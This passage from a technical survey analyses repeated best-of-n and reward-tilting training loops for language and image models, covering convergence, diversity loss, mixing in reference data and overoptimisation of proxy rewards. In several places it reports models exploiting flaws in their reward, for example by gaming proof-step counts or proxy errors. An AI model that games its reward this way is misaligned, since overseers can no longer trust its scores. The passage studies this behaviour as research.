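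The strength of repeated tilts grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the effective n of repeated best-of-n grows exponentially. This is because best-of-n compares each response with samples from the current anchor, which improve every round. If ties are rare, the first round of best-of-2 multiplies a response's probability by 2F, where F is the fraction of the original model's samples that the response outscores. The second round multiplies it by 2F² and the third by 2F⁴. The product is 8F⁷, the same factor as one round of best-of-8.

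Composition can help a developer who has a particular target in mind. *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning* (Pachebat, Conforti and colleagues, 2025) splits one strong tilt of a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, into many weak ones. Each weak tilt is applied to the result of the last, until together they add up to the strong one. The paper tests the method on a two-dimensional mixture of normal distributions, for which the exact target is known. Weak tilts are much easier to estimate. If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, estimating Z to within roughly 10% takes about 3 × 10^45 samples for a single tilt with beta = 0.1. Ten successive tilts with beta = 1 produce the same distribution, and each needs only about 170 samples for the same accuracy.

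A loop with no planned end goes past any such target. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this accumulated tilting and says it causes reward hacking in image generators, where the model learns to exploit flaws in the reward. Many methods move the anchor only part of the way toward the student each time. If the anchor's log-probabilities moved a tenth of the way, the tilt would build up a tenth as fast. Zhu and colleagues argue that such averaging delays the accumulation but doesn't stop it, unless something also ties the student to the original model.

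### Five rounds of the example

The table shows the four-response example over five perfect rounds of best-of-2 with a moving anchor. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability. It is zero for a model that always gives the same response, and 1.39 nats for one that gives four responses equally often.

| Round | Equivalent N | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | Entropy (nats) | KL from reference (nats) |
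|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.28 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 1.54 | 1.34 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 2.08 | 1.16 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 2.51 | 0.86 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 2.81 | 0.50 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 2.97 | 0.15 | 2.13 |

Entropy rises in the first round because selection removes most of the probability of A, which had been the worst and most common response. A developer who measured diversity after one round would find an improvement. From the second round on, probability concentrates on fewer and fewer responses. The share of C, the second-best response, doubles in two rounds and then falls nearly to zero.

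The mean reward rises by 0.54 in each of the first two rounds, then by 0.43, 0.30 and 0.15. The gains shrink even with a perfect student and a perfect reward, so a plateau in a real loop doesn't by itself mean something has gone wrong.

The other two recipes from the first section converge to the same result at different speeds. Under repeated tilts with beta = 1, D's share rises from 0.10 to 0.43, 0.75, 0.90, 0.96 and 0.99 over five rounds. When a user picks from two samples each time, it rises from 0.10 to 0.17, 0.27, 0.39, 0.53 and 0.67. The user sometimes picks the worse sample, which slows the rise but doesn't reverse it.

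### Distance from the reference

Rounds of best-of-n combine into one selection, so the bound that Beirami and colleagues proved for a single selection covers the whole loop. After M rounds, the KL divergence from the reference model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, where N = n^M. Ten rounds of best-of-2 give N = 1,024 and a bound of 6.93 − 1.00 = 5.93 nats. After the first few rounds, each further round of best-of-2 adds about log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the bound.

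In the example, this bound is useless by round five, when it reaches 2.50 nats and exceeds the maximum possible divergence of 2.30. The bound is much more accurate for long texts, where each individual response is rare. Beirami and colleagues proved that if no response has a probability above δ under the reference model, the bound exceeds the true value by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. For N = 1,024 and δ = one in a billion, that is 0.002 nats. A language model writing long answers would therefore move away from its reference at a nearly constant 0.69 nats per round, as long as its best answers stayed rare under the reference model relative to N.

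Win rates can hide this movement. If ties are rare, the new student beats the previous one in two thirds of comparisons in every round. Its response is the best of two draws from the previous student, the opposing response is a third draw, and each of the three is equally likely to be the best. Against the original model, the win rate is N/(N + 1), which rises from 67% to 80%, 89%, 94% and 97% over five rounds and can then rise little further. Comparing each student with the previous one would thus suggest steady progress, even when comparisons with the original model suggest that the same loop has nearly stopped improving.

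Exponential growth in N also makes very rare responses reachable in theory. Suppose the best response has a probability of one in a million. After ten perfect rounds of best-of-2, its probability is only 0.1%, but it rises to 65% after twenty rounds and 98% after twenty-two.

### Where the loop stops

Ferbach and colleagues prove where a loop of this kind ends up when users pick one of K samples and each new model trains only on the picks. Their first result says how much each round must gain. Writing r* for the highest reward that the initial model can reach,

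mean of exp(r) after the round ≥ mean of exp(r) before + ((K − 1)/K) × variance of exp(r) / exp(r*)

The variance appears because a user's choice between two responses affects the reward only if one response is better than the other. In the proof, the exact gain is an average over sets of K samples, in which each pair contributes the squared difference between its two values of exp(r). In the four-response example with K = 2, the mean of exp(r) starts at 4.70 and its variance is 31.8, so the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.79, compared with an actual gain of 1.82.

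The mean of exp(r) cannot exceed exp(r*), so the gains over all rounds have a finite sum. The variances that drive these gains must then have a finite sum too, so they tend to zero.

A model whose responses all have the same reward doesn't change, even if that reward is low. But Ferbach and colleagues also show that the share of responses above any reward threshold never falls, so the loop can't settle on mediocre responses if the initial model sometimes gives better ones. If the initial model gives the best responses with positive probability, the loop converges to the initial model restricted to those responses, with their probabilities scaled up to add to one.

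Responses with equal rewards keep their original ratio throughout, because selection multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Suppose D consists of two equally good answers, one with probability 0.07 and the other with 0.03. The loop ends with the first at 0.70 and the second at 0.30. Some diversity therefore survives, but only among responses that tie exactly for the highest reward. A reward model that returns scores with many decimal places will rarely produce such ties, so any difference in score, however meaningless, eventually determines which response remains.

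The limit also depends on the reward having a ceiling. If rewards followed a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, a tilt with beta = 1 would raise the mean by 1 and leave the standard deviation unchanged, so every round would gain as much as the first, indefinitely. Real reward models have a highest achievable score, but a loop still far below it can show nearly constant gains for a while.

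These results imply that even a perfect loop ends with responses that the initial model could already write. A single best-of-N selection with a large enough N would find the same responses, but repeated rounds make that selection computationally practical. In expert iteration on Hex, by contrast, each round used the stronger network to guide a new search that could find moves the network alone would not have picked.

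### How many rounds it takes

Many developers keep only the samples that succeed at a task, such as those with a correct final answer, and fine-tune on them. A perfect round multiplies each response's probability by its chance of success, R, and renormalises, so k rounds multiply it by R^k. Reinforcement learning researchers have long studied this update as reward-weighted regression, and *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) proved that it reaches an optimum. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, worked out how many rounds this takes.

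Let s be the initial probability of the best responses, R₁ their chance of success and R₂ that of the second-best. When each response counts as a single choice, the average success rate comes within ε of R₁ after at most

k = log((1 − s)/(s × ε)) / log(R₁/R₂)

rounds. With s = 0.1, ε = 0.001, R₁ = 0.9 and R₂ = 0.6, this gives 23 rounds. Lowering s to one in a million raises it to only 52, since rarity enters through a logarithm. But if the second-best response succeeds 89% of the time instead of 60%, the figure for s = 0.1 jumps from 23 to 815. For such cases, Brun and Sun prove a second bound, log(1/s)/ε, which doesn't depend on R₂ but grows faster as ε shrinks.

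The slow case has little effect on the reward, because a model that gives the 89% response instead of the 90% one loses almost nothing. It has more effect on diversity, because nearly equal responses can coexist for hundreds of rounds, even though only one eventually survives under the limit theorem.

At the other extreme, a checker might pass or fail each response with certainty, as a test of a mathematical answer does, so every R is 0 or 1. The first perfect round removes all the failures, and later rounds change nothing. If a real loop with such a checker keeps improving after its first round, the cause must be something outside the perfect case, such as a student that had not yet matched its target or that applied what it learned on one problem to another.

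### Mixing the reference back in

To keep the loop from concentrating on a few responses, a developer can add data from the reference model, or from the people it originally learned from, to every round. Ferbach and colleagues study a mixture with λ parts selected samples to one part reference data:

next model = (1/(1 + λ)) × reference + (λ/(1 + λ)) × selected distribution

When each round trains on a mix of reference data and selected samples, the mean of exp(r) provably stays above its starting value by at least a fixed amount. If λ, the ratio of selected samples to reference data, is less than 1/(K − 1), the KL divergence from the reference also provably never exceeds −log(1 − λ(K − 1)), however many rounds follow. This condition means that selected samples make up less than 1/K of the training data. Selection can multiply a response's probability by at most K, so below this threshold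 the reference data dilute each increase enough to keep the total increase bounded.

Suppose a user picks from two samples in the four-response example, and selected samples make up a third of the data (λ = 1/2). The theorem then limits the divergence to 0.69 nats, but the loop settles at 0.02 nats, with probabilities of 0.33 for A, 0.29 for B, 0.24 for C and 0.15 for D. Its mean reward settles at 1.20, lower than the 1.37 that a single round reached without the safeguard of reference data.

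A larger λ allows more improvement. Above the threshold, the theorem no longer limits the divergence, but complete collapse is still impossible because every response keeps at least 1/(1 + λ) of its reference probability. This minimum applies to bad responses too. With nine parts selected samples to one part reference data, for instance, A can never fall below 0.04.

Ferbach and colleagues illustrated both regimes with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten object classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and used simulated user choices to keep 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, almost all the generated images were aeroplanes after ten rounds without real data. In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it thought most likely. Although this reward was not tied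 to a particular class, the class proportions grew increasingly uneven, presumably because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. With real images mixed in at λ = 1/2, the proportions stayed roughly equal, while the mean reward rose and then levelled off.

### The loop as a game

*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) describes the end point of repeated best-of-n as a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a model. A player's payoff is the average, over its model's responses, of the log probability that a response scores at least as high as one from the opponent's model. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching models if the other does not.

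Repeated best-of-n with a moving anchor provably converges, again to the initial model restricted to its best responses. This limit is an equilibrium when both players choose it, so no other model can beat it in more than half of comparisons, counting ties as half a win. In a test on 20 artificial prompts, each with 100 possible responses and random rewards, the loop approached the predicted limit.

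Their version with the reference mixed in multiplies probabilities where Ferbach and colleagues add them. The next model is proportional to a product of powers of the selected distribution, the current model and the reference, with exponents that add up to one. For suitable exponents, Yang, Mei and colleagues prove that the loop converges to an equilibrium of the same game with a penalty of beta times the KL divergence from the reference. The equilibrium satisfies

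equilibrium(y) ∝ reference(y) × F(y)^(1/beta)

where F(y) is now the probability that a draw from the equilibrium itself scores no higher than y.

The theorem does not say how far from the reference this equilibrium lies, but the equation has a simple solution when every individual response is rare. If beta is greater than 1, the equilibrium is best-of-N of the reference with

N = beta/(beta − 1)

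For beta = 2, the loop ends at best-of-2, the same result as a single round without mixing. For beta = 1.1, it ends at best-of-11. If beta is 1 or less, no finite N satisfies the equation, and the loop keeps moving toward the top-ranked responses despite the reference.

The tipping point arises because best-of-n multiplies the effective N by n, while taking a power of the selected distribution shrinks it. If the product contains only the selected distribution and the reference, the loop stops at a finite N only when the selected distribution's exponent is below 1/n. Ferbach and colleagues' bound on the divergence requires the same threshold, with K in place of n. Past the threshold, adding reference data still keeps every response above a minimum probability, but multiplying by a power of the reference does not. A developer can therefore include a KL penalty or a reference term in every round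 and still have a loop that concentrates almost as if the term were absent.

### What the perfect case leaves out

All these theorems apply to whatever reward the loop uses, so if that reward is wrong, they guarantee convergence to the responses it overrates. Most of them also assume a fixed reward, although people's tastes may shift as they see more of a model's output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models preferences that move a little toward the model's typical output after every round. Without reference data, the loop can then end at any single response, including one that users would have ranked last at the start. If a response starts with a large enough share of the model's output and preferences already lean toward it, its share and the preference for it both grow until the model produces only that response.

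Wei and colleagues prove that enough reference data restores a single end point, which the loop reaches from any start. The guarantee is weak in practice because it relies on a bound for how much one round of selection can magnify the difference between two models. With their reward scale and the sharpness of users' choices set to 1, that bound is about 139, so even with fixed preferences, the proof covers only mixtures with less than 1% selected samples. The four-response loop above settled when selected samples made up a third of the data, so the true limit is probably much higher.

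Using a single reward is also a simplification. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, show that alternating at random between two sufficiently different rewards can preserve the outputs favoured under each. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) adds random variation between curators and reaches the same limit as Ferbach and colleagues when that variation is ignored.

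The assumption of a perfect student leaves out the possibility that a rare response is never sampled in practice. In the calculation above, a one-in-a-million response took over after about twenty rounds because its probability nearly doubled each time. A real first round might draw a few hundred thousand samples across all its prompts without producing that response, and training would then have no example of it to reinforce.

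The theorems also treat each prompt separately, as if the developer could set the probabilities for one question without affecting any other. But a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on better answers to easy problems may make a correct answer to a hard problem far more likely than selection on that problem alone could. Training may also carry a habit from one kind of prompt to another where it is unwanted.

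## Do measured gains keep growing from round to round?

In the ideal case, a loop with a moving anchor gains reward every round until it runs out of better responses to promote. In practice, loops usually make most of their measurable progress in the first two or three rounds. After that, the training reward can keep rising for as long as the loop runs, but scores on outside tests often level off or fall.

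### The training reward keeps rising

Sessa and colleagues compared fixed and moving anchors on XSum, using the same T5 student and reward model as in their test of divergences. In three runs, they kept the anchor fixed and trained the student towards best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16. In two others, they trained it towards only best-of-2 or best-of-4, but replaced the anchor with a copy of the student every 1,000 training steps.

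The fixed-anchor runs all levelled off, best-of-4 first and best-of-16 last. The moving-anchor runs kept gaining reward, and the run with n = 4 gained faster. The composition rule predicts this. With perfect students, repeated best-of-2 matches best-of-16 after four rounds (4,000 steps), repeated best-of-4 matches it after two, and both exceed it in later rounds.

At a given KL divergence from the reference model, though, the moving-anchor runs got about the same reward as the fixed-anchor runs. They ended with higher reward because they moved farther from the reference model. With repeated rounds, the developer can use a small n, which keeps estimation errors small, and can stop at any point instead of choosing N in advance.

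J-BOND behaved similarly on the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model. Its reward kept rising and its KL divergence grew linearly, much as in the perfect case, which adds a constant 0.69 nats per round. Sessa and colleagues also ran REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, with four strengths of KL penalty against the original model. Stronger penalties gave lower rewards, and J-BOND reached a higher reward than all four at the same KL. Moving the anchor a fiftieth of the way toward the student at every step gave the same reward as copying the student every 50 steps, but with a clearly lower KL.

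As in the earlier XSum tests, the same reward model guided the training and scored the results. The curves support the theory about moving anchors, but they aren't evidence that readers would prefer the later summaries.

### Three rounds on chat models

Repeated loops for language models became common in 2023. RAFT, the reward-ranked fine-tuning described earlier, ran until its reward stopped rising. Google DeepMind's ReST, from the same year, drew a large batch of translations from the student and fine-tuned on it several times, raising the reward threshold each time, before drawing a new batch. Its successor, ReST-EM, kept only solutions that passed an automatic check and restarted every round from the base model. More rounds kept helping on mathematics, but on programming problems most of the gain came in the first round, and further rounds made the model worse.

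Meta trained its Llama 2 chat model in five rounds in 2023, collecting new human comparisons and updating the reward model each time. It trained the third version only on samples from the second, and that version lost some abilities, such as writing rhyming verse. Meta then put the best samples from all earlier versions back into the training pool. Later training loops have often kept old samples for the same reason.

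Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO, 2024) runs for three rounds. It samples several responses per prompt, estimates how often each would beat the others, and trains the student to match those win rates. Yang and colleagues analysed best-of-n as a game and reran SPPO alongside a variant of J-BOND and their own method, WIND. WIND solves a closely related game with a KL penalty and needs only two responses per prompt.

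All three methods started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used 20,000 prompts from the public UltraFeedback collection in each round. A small model called PairRM judged which responses were better. The four tests cover grade-school mathematics (GSM8k), choosing a sensible ending for a passage (HellaSwag), general knowledge (MMLU) and two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10 (MT-Bench). Each cell gives the scores after rounds one, two and three.

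| Method | GSM8k | HellaSwag | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIND | 75.8, 76.2, 77.2 | 78.7, 79.1, 79.3 | 65.8, 65.8, 65.9 | 7.99, 8.06, 8.20 |
| J-BOND variant | 76.1, 75.7, 76.1 | 77.7, 77.5, 77.4 | 65.7, 65.9, 65.8 | 7.86, 7.85, 7.78 |
| SPPO | 75.4, 75.1, 74.9 | 79.8, 80.4, 80.9 | 65.7, 65.7, 65.6 | 8.03, 7.94, 7.91 |

WIND was still improving when the experiment ended. Yang and colleagues write that both competitors got worse with more rounds, but SPPO improved on HellaSwag every round and finished with the highest score there. These changes are all small. WIND's gain on GSM8k between rounds one and three amounts to about 18 more correct answers out of 1,319. The four tests also measure side effects of the training, since the loops optimised for PairRM's preferences and none of the tests uses PairRM. A model could improve steadily at its training objective while its mathematics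 score moved up or down by a point.

### How people judged a second round

*TS-Align* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) measured preference directly. In each of two rounds, Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, generated 16 responses to each of 30,000 prompts. A small reward model picked the best and worst responses, a 13-billion-parameter reward model checked their order, and DPO trained Alpaca-7B on the pairs. Between rounds, the small reward model also learned from the large one.

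GPT-4 Turbo then compared each student with the original Alpaca on seven test sets. The average win rate was 65.7% after one round and 69.7% after two. Win rates exaggerate the slowdown because they can't pass 100%. The Bradley-Terry formula converts them to reward gaps over the original model of 0.65 after one round and 0.83 after two, so the second round added a little over a quarter as much as the first.

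Human judges saw a larger second gain. On a sample of Alpaca-Eval prompts, they preferred the student to the original 61.5% of the time after one round and 70.0% after two. With ties left out, the reward gap rose from 0.56 to 0.95. On a second test set, IFEval, their preference rose from 56.5% to 63.0%. The sample had only 200 prompts, so the sizes of the gains are rough, but their direction matches GPT-4's judgments.

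The second round produced a larger gain with a larger reward model. When Zhang and colleagues used only the small reward model and kept it fixed, the second round raised the average win rate, as judged by GPT-4, by 1.8 points. When they used only the large one, the gain was 4.5 points. The starting model, number of prompts and training method were the same, so a loop may stall because its reward model can no longer distinguish between the trained model's responses, even though a stronger one still could.

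### Longer loops in 2025 and 2026

Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026), in *ImProver 2*, ran up to four rounds on a task with an exact score. Their 7-billion-parameter student rewrote mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They trained it separately for three goals: fewer proof steps, more self-contained subproofs, and fewer outside lemmas cited by name. In every round, the student attempted the same set of training theorems and Lean rejected the rewrites that failed. They then trained the student with a variant of DPO on pairs in which one rewrite scored better, including some pairs from earlier rounds.

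The student was tested on theorems from other files, and only the best of its 16 attempts at each counted. Before any training, it removed an average of 0.236 steps per proof when its prompt included background information about the theorem. After successive rounds, it removed 0.265, 0.318, 0.330 and 0.299. For subproofs, the average gain rose from 0.007 to 0.062, 0.134 and 0.143, then fell to 0.096. For lemmas, it rose from 0.056 to a peak of 0.206 in round two, then fell to 0.165 in round three, where that run ended.

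The second round gained more than the first on two of the three goals, so a developer who stopped after one round would have missed the larger gain. Ahuja and colleagues attribute the later decline to saturation, meaning that the student had learned the common rewrites and the remaining examples were narrower or noisier. Their other figures suggest more than one problem. In the last round on proof length, the share of proofs that got shorter rose from 12.1% to 13.1%, so each success must have saved less, roughly 2.3 steps instead of 2.7. In the last round on lemmas, the share of theorems with a valid rewrite fell from 46% to 37%. It had been 75% before training, when the student made safer edits that rarely achieved anything.

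Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, imitated the way a company updates a deployed chatbot. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen student negotiated with a fixed copy of its original self in six games, such as selling a used item or dividing camping supplies. In each of four rounds, the researchers collected 400 conversations from the current student, fitted a new network to predict the final outcome from any message, and used GRPO to train the student to write messages that the network rated highly. The score is the value of the deal to the student, reduced by 10% for every turn it takes.

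On new scenarios, the student improved on its starting score in all six games. In five of them, it scored as well after round four as at its best checkpoint. In the sixth, Alliance, where two parties settle five issues in a joint project, its score rose from 0.48 to 0.65 at the best checkpoint but fell to 0.51 by the end of round four.

Jiang and colleagues attribute such plateaus and declines to a ceiling on agreement. In Alliance, 81% of training conversations ended in a deal at the start and 97% after one round, so later gains had to come from better deals. This explains a slowdown but not the fall, because the agreement rate was still 96% in round four. The student's deals were also far from the best possible. The scenario generator gives both parties the same favourite option on each of the five issues, so a deal on those options would be worth 2 points before the reduction for time.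 Even after five turns of negotiation, it would score 1.31, about twice the student's best score.

The same experiments included the simplest form of preference distillation, which fine-tunes the student each round on its own messages from conversations that ended in agreement. After four rounds, scores on new scenarios had risen by no more than 0.05 in five games. In Deal or No Deal, which involves dividing books, hats and balls, the score fell from 0.52 to 0.24. The filter counted bad deals as successes, so there was little reason to expect more rounds to improve the terms.

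*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) tested whether it helps to draw new samples from the model as it improves. It trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 73 counting problems that the model could sometimes solve. One run drew 192 solutions per problem from the starting model and fine-tuned on the correct ones. Another drew 64 per problem in each of three rounds, so both had 14,016 samples to choose from. Accuracy on new problems was 67.3% before training, 66.9% after the single round and 70.1% after the three rounds. The 3.2-point difference between the two runs has a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 6.2. GRPO, which drew new samples at each of its 300 steps, reached 77.8%, but it also learned from failed solutions and drew about a third more samples, so its higher accuracy can't be attributed to fresh sampling alone.

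Repeating the training without new judgement can be destructive. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) began with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and a retrained version that solved more problems with shorter reasoning. They doubled the difference between the two models' logits to create a teacher twice as far from the original as the retrained version was, then distilled that teacher into a student. They then repeated the process with the student in place of the retrained version.

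Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 30.0% to 37.5% in the first round, then fell to 29.2% in the second and 14.6% in the third. The average response shrank from 12,602 tokens to 7,441, 5,631 and then 4,294. If each student had learned perfectly, the three rounds would have multiplied the original change by 2, 4 and 8. Yet a model trained in a single round to multiply the change by 10 scored 29.6%, about twice the third-round result. Something besides the size of the change must therefore have built up, probably each student's errors, which the next round doubled along with everything else.

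### A laboratory's production loop

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent account of a commercial loop. It describes 15 versions of the model behind the company's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, built between January 2024 and September 2025. After each release, the team selects recent conversations, and annotators rank alternative responses to them. The team trains reward models on these rankings, uses them to pick the best responses to recent user messages, and trains the next version with fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. It rebuilds the set of selected responses for every update to keep them close to what the current model would write.

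Before the public launch, each new version generally beat its predecessor in side-by-side human comparisons. Of the eight versions released afterwards, seven increased engagement over the baseline in week-long tests on randomly chosen users. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth of engagement and 19.4% in depth. Over the whole project, the rate at which the model followed its character's instructions rose from 59.2% to 84.8%.

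This loop evidently did not stop producing gains after three rounds. But the reward models, the prompts, the annotators' questions and the product all changed along the way, and the characters gained the ability to generate images. The results are evidence for repeating the whole cycle with new human judgements, but they don't separate the effect of another round from the effects of these changes.

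### Where the marginal gain disappears

The table below gives the change in each round for the loops with published scores. The proof-writing rows start from the untrained student with the same background information in its prompt, and the win-rate row starts from 50%.

| Loop and measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and colleagues, steps removed per proof | +0.029 | +0.053 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
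| Ahuja and colleagues, subproofs added | +0.055 | +0.072 | +0.009 | −0.047 |
| Ahuja and colleagues, lemmas removed | +0.081 | +0.069 | −0.041 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, win rate over original (points) | +15.7 | +4.0 | – | – |
| Yang and colleagues, WIND on GSM8k (points) | – | +0.4 | +1.0 | – |
| Yang and colleagues, SPPO on GSM8k (points) | – | −0.3 | −0.2 | – |
| Jiang and colleagues, agreement in Alliance (points) | +15.8 | −0.8 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
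| Jiang and colleagues, agreement in Job Interview (points) | +7.2 | +3.1 | +0.9 | +2.6 |
| Jiang and colleagues, agreement over camping supplies (points) | −0.3 | +6.3 | +1.5 | +1.8 |
| Zhu and colleagues, AIME 2024 accuracy (points) | +7.5 | −8.3 | −14.6 | – |

Gains in proof-writing were almost gone by round three and negative by round four. Agreement in the game Alliance stopped rising after one round, while results in two other games were still improving after four. WIND and the preference loop on Alpaca ended before any decline appeared. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) reports that models that judge their own responses also make large early gains and then plateau.

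At least three different conditions can produce a plateau, and they call for different remedies.

One reason gains can stop growing is that the student's samples no longer differ in reward. Selection then can't favor any sample over another, as in the limit that Ferbach and colleagues describe. This can happen even before training. In Chaudhry's experiment, the untrained model solved 27 of 100 training problems of mixed difficulty either every time or never in eight attempts. GRPO learns nothing from such a group of samples. Drawing more samples or raising the temperature may restore some variation.

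Better responses can exist even when the samples vary little. Much better deals were available in Alliance, but a student that always negotiates the same way will seldom try them. Jiang and colleagues warn that a nearly deterministic student also gives the outcome-predicting network reliable information about only a few kinds of message. They did not test whether this caused the decline in Alliance.

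A second possibility is that the student has learned all it can from the training prompts, although it could still improve on others. This is a plausible explanation for the proof-writing loop, which returned to the same theorems each round. Keeping only successful samples worsens the problem, because most of them come from easy prompts. In Chaudhry's mixed set, about a third of the problems were hard, but they provided only 595 of the 7,961 correct solutions, or 7%. The student therefore spent most of its training on problems it could already solve. Training on new prompts would test this explanation. SPPO and the J-BOND variant received new prompts every round and still made no progress on GSM8k, so exhausted prompts don't explain their results there.

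Finally, the student may still be improving in ways that the benchmark can't measure. Agreement rates of 97% or more can't rise much further, even if the deals keep getting better. Win rates against the original model have the same problem once they approach 100%. Harder tests, or measuring the size of the reward instead of counting wins, would reveal any such improvement. A ceiling can't explain the GSM8k results, because the students still missed about a quarter of the questions.

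None of the three explains why a student would get much worse, as in the realignment experiment. A student with nothing left to learn should stay the same. Accuracy fell as responses kept getting shorter, which suggests that training was still changing the student and had shortened its responses past the point where brevity helped.

### Verified gains and human preference

Most of the loops with exact scores in every round rely on automatic checks, and it is uncertain how far their results apply to human preferences. Lean guarantees that a rewritten proof is correct, but the scores are counts of steps, subproofs and named lemmas. A student model can reduce the number of named lemmas by calling an automated procedure that uses the same lemmas internally. Ahuja and colleagues call their measures proxies and did not ask proof library maintainers whether they preferred the new versions.

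The negotiation scores measure only the student's side of the deal. In Job Interview, where the student plays the recruiter, the share of conversations in which it revealed its priorities fell from 25% to 11% over four rounds. This may be good bargaining, but it might not be an improvement for the job candidate.

Accuracy on randomly sampled responses can rise for reasons that have little to do with better reasoning, so that score alone can mislead developers. Chaudhry trained one model with a reward for any finished response that stated an answer in the requested form, right or wrong. The model's accuracy rose from 42.5% to 60.3% when it sampled its responses at random, but fell from 67.3% to 63.7% when it always chose the most likely token. The rise in sampled accuracy was larger than the gain from any single round of fine-tuning on correct solutions.

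There is little direct human evidence over many rounds. The human comparisons on Alpaca cover two rounds. Meta's cover more, but before launch Meta compared each version with the previous one, which can hide a plateau, as the perfect case showed. Meta's public tests measured how widely and how much people used the characters, but people may talk longer to a chatbot without benefiting.

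## What happens when the reward only approximates what people want?

A learned reward model ranks some responses differently from how people would, and a loop that relies on it repeats those errors in every round. The true reward can then rise at first and later fall while the proxy reward keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimisation.

In the four-response example, one error in the proxy is enough to cause this. The true rewards of A, B, C and D are still 0, 1, 2 and 3, but suppose the proxy scores C at 3 and D at 2. The table shows five perfect rounds of best-of-2 with a moving anchor. The last column gives the share of pairs of different responses from the current student that the proxy ranks correctly.

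| Round | A | B | C | D | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 94% |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 1.71 | 1.50 | 85% |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 2.32 | 1.90 | 65% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 2.77 | 2.05 | 37% |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 2.97 | 2.02 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1% |

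The true reward peaks at 2.05 in round three and then falls to 2.00. This drop is small compared with the total loss from the proxy's error, since a correct proxy would have raised the true reward to 2.97 by round five. D's share grows at first, from 0.10 to 0.17, because D outscores A and B, which make up most of the early output. Once C dominates the output, D loses nearly every comparison and disappears.

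The proxy's accuracy on the student's output falls from 94% to 1%, even though the proxy never changes. The early rounds remove A and B, which the proxy ranks correctly, and leave mostly the one comparison it gets wrong. A developer who kept testing the proxy on the original model's responses would still measure 94%.

The earlier the developer corrects the proxy, the fewer rounds recovery takes. If the correction comes after round two, three more perfect rounds would raise D to 77% of responses. If it comes after round five, when D makes up only 0.08%, it would take ten rounds to bring D above half. The mistake is also harder to find by then. About 200 of 1,000 random pairs from the round-two student would include both C and D, compared with one or two from the round-five student. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) warns that in real training, ordinary sampling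 may never find such a rare response.

### Noise and unfamiliar outputs

A reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so more rounds can't average its errors away. If it overrates a response by 0.5, a tilt with beta = 1 makes that response exp(0.5) ≈ 1.6 times too probable relative to the others after one round, and exp(2.5) ≈ 12 times after five. If a person picks between two samples instead, their random errors only slow the loop.

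Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, separate several ways in which a proxy can fail. In the mildest, the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise. If both follow normal distributions, the true reward rises by a fixed share of any rise in the proxy:

true gain / proxy gain = variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

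If a proxy of this kind orders 75% of random pairs correctly, it contains as much noise as signal, so half of every apparent gain is real. The noise makes optimization less efficient, but the true reward never falls.

The true reward falls only if the proxy becomes less reliable as the student changes. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, even at lengths absent from that data. Repeated rounds make such errors more likely because each one moves the student farther from the responses that people compared.

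### How the true reward rises and falls

Measuring the fall precisely would take many human judgements. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's choices between pairs of responses. They then optimised against each proxy and scored the results with the large model, whose score they defined as the true reward.

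Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, they found that the true reward followed two simple curves:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

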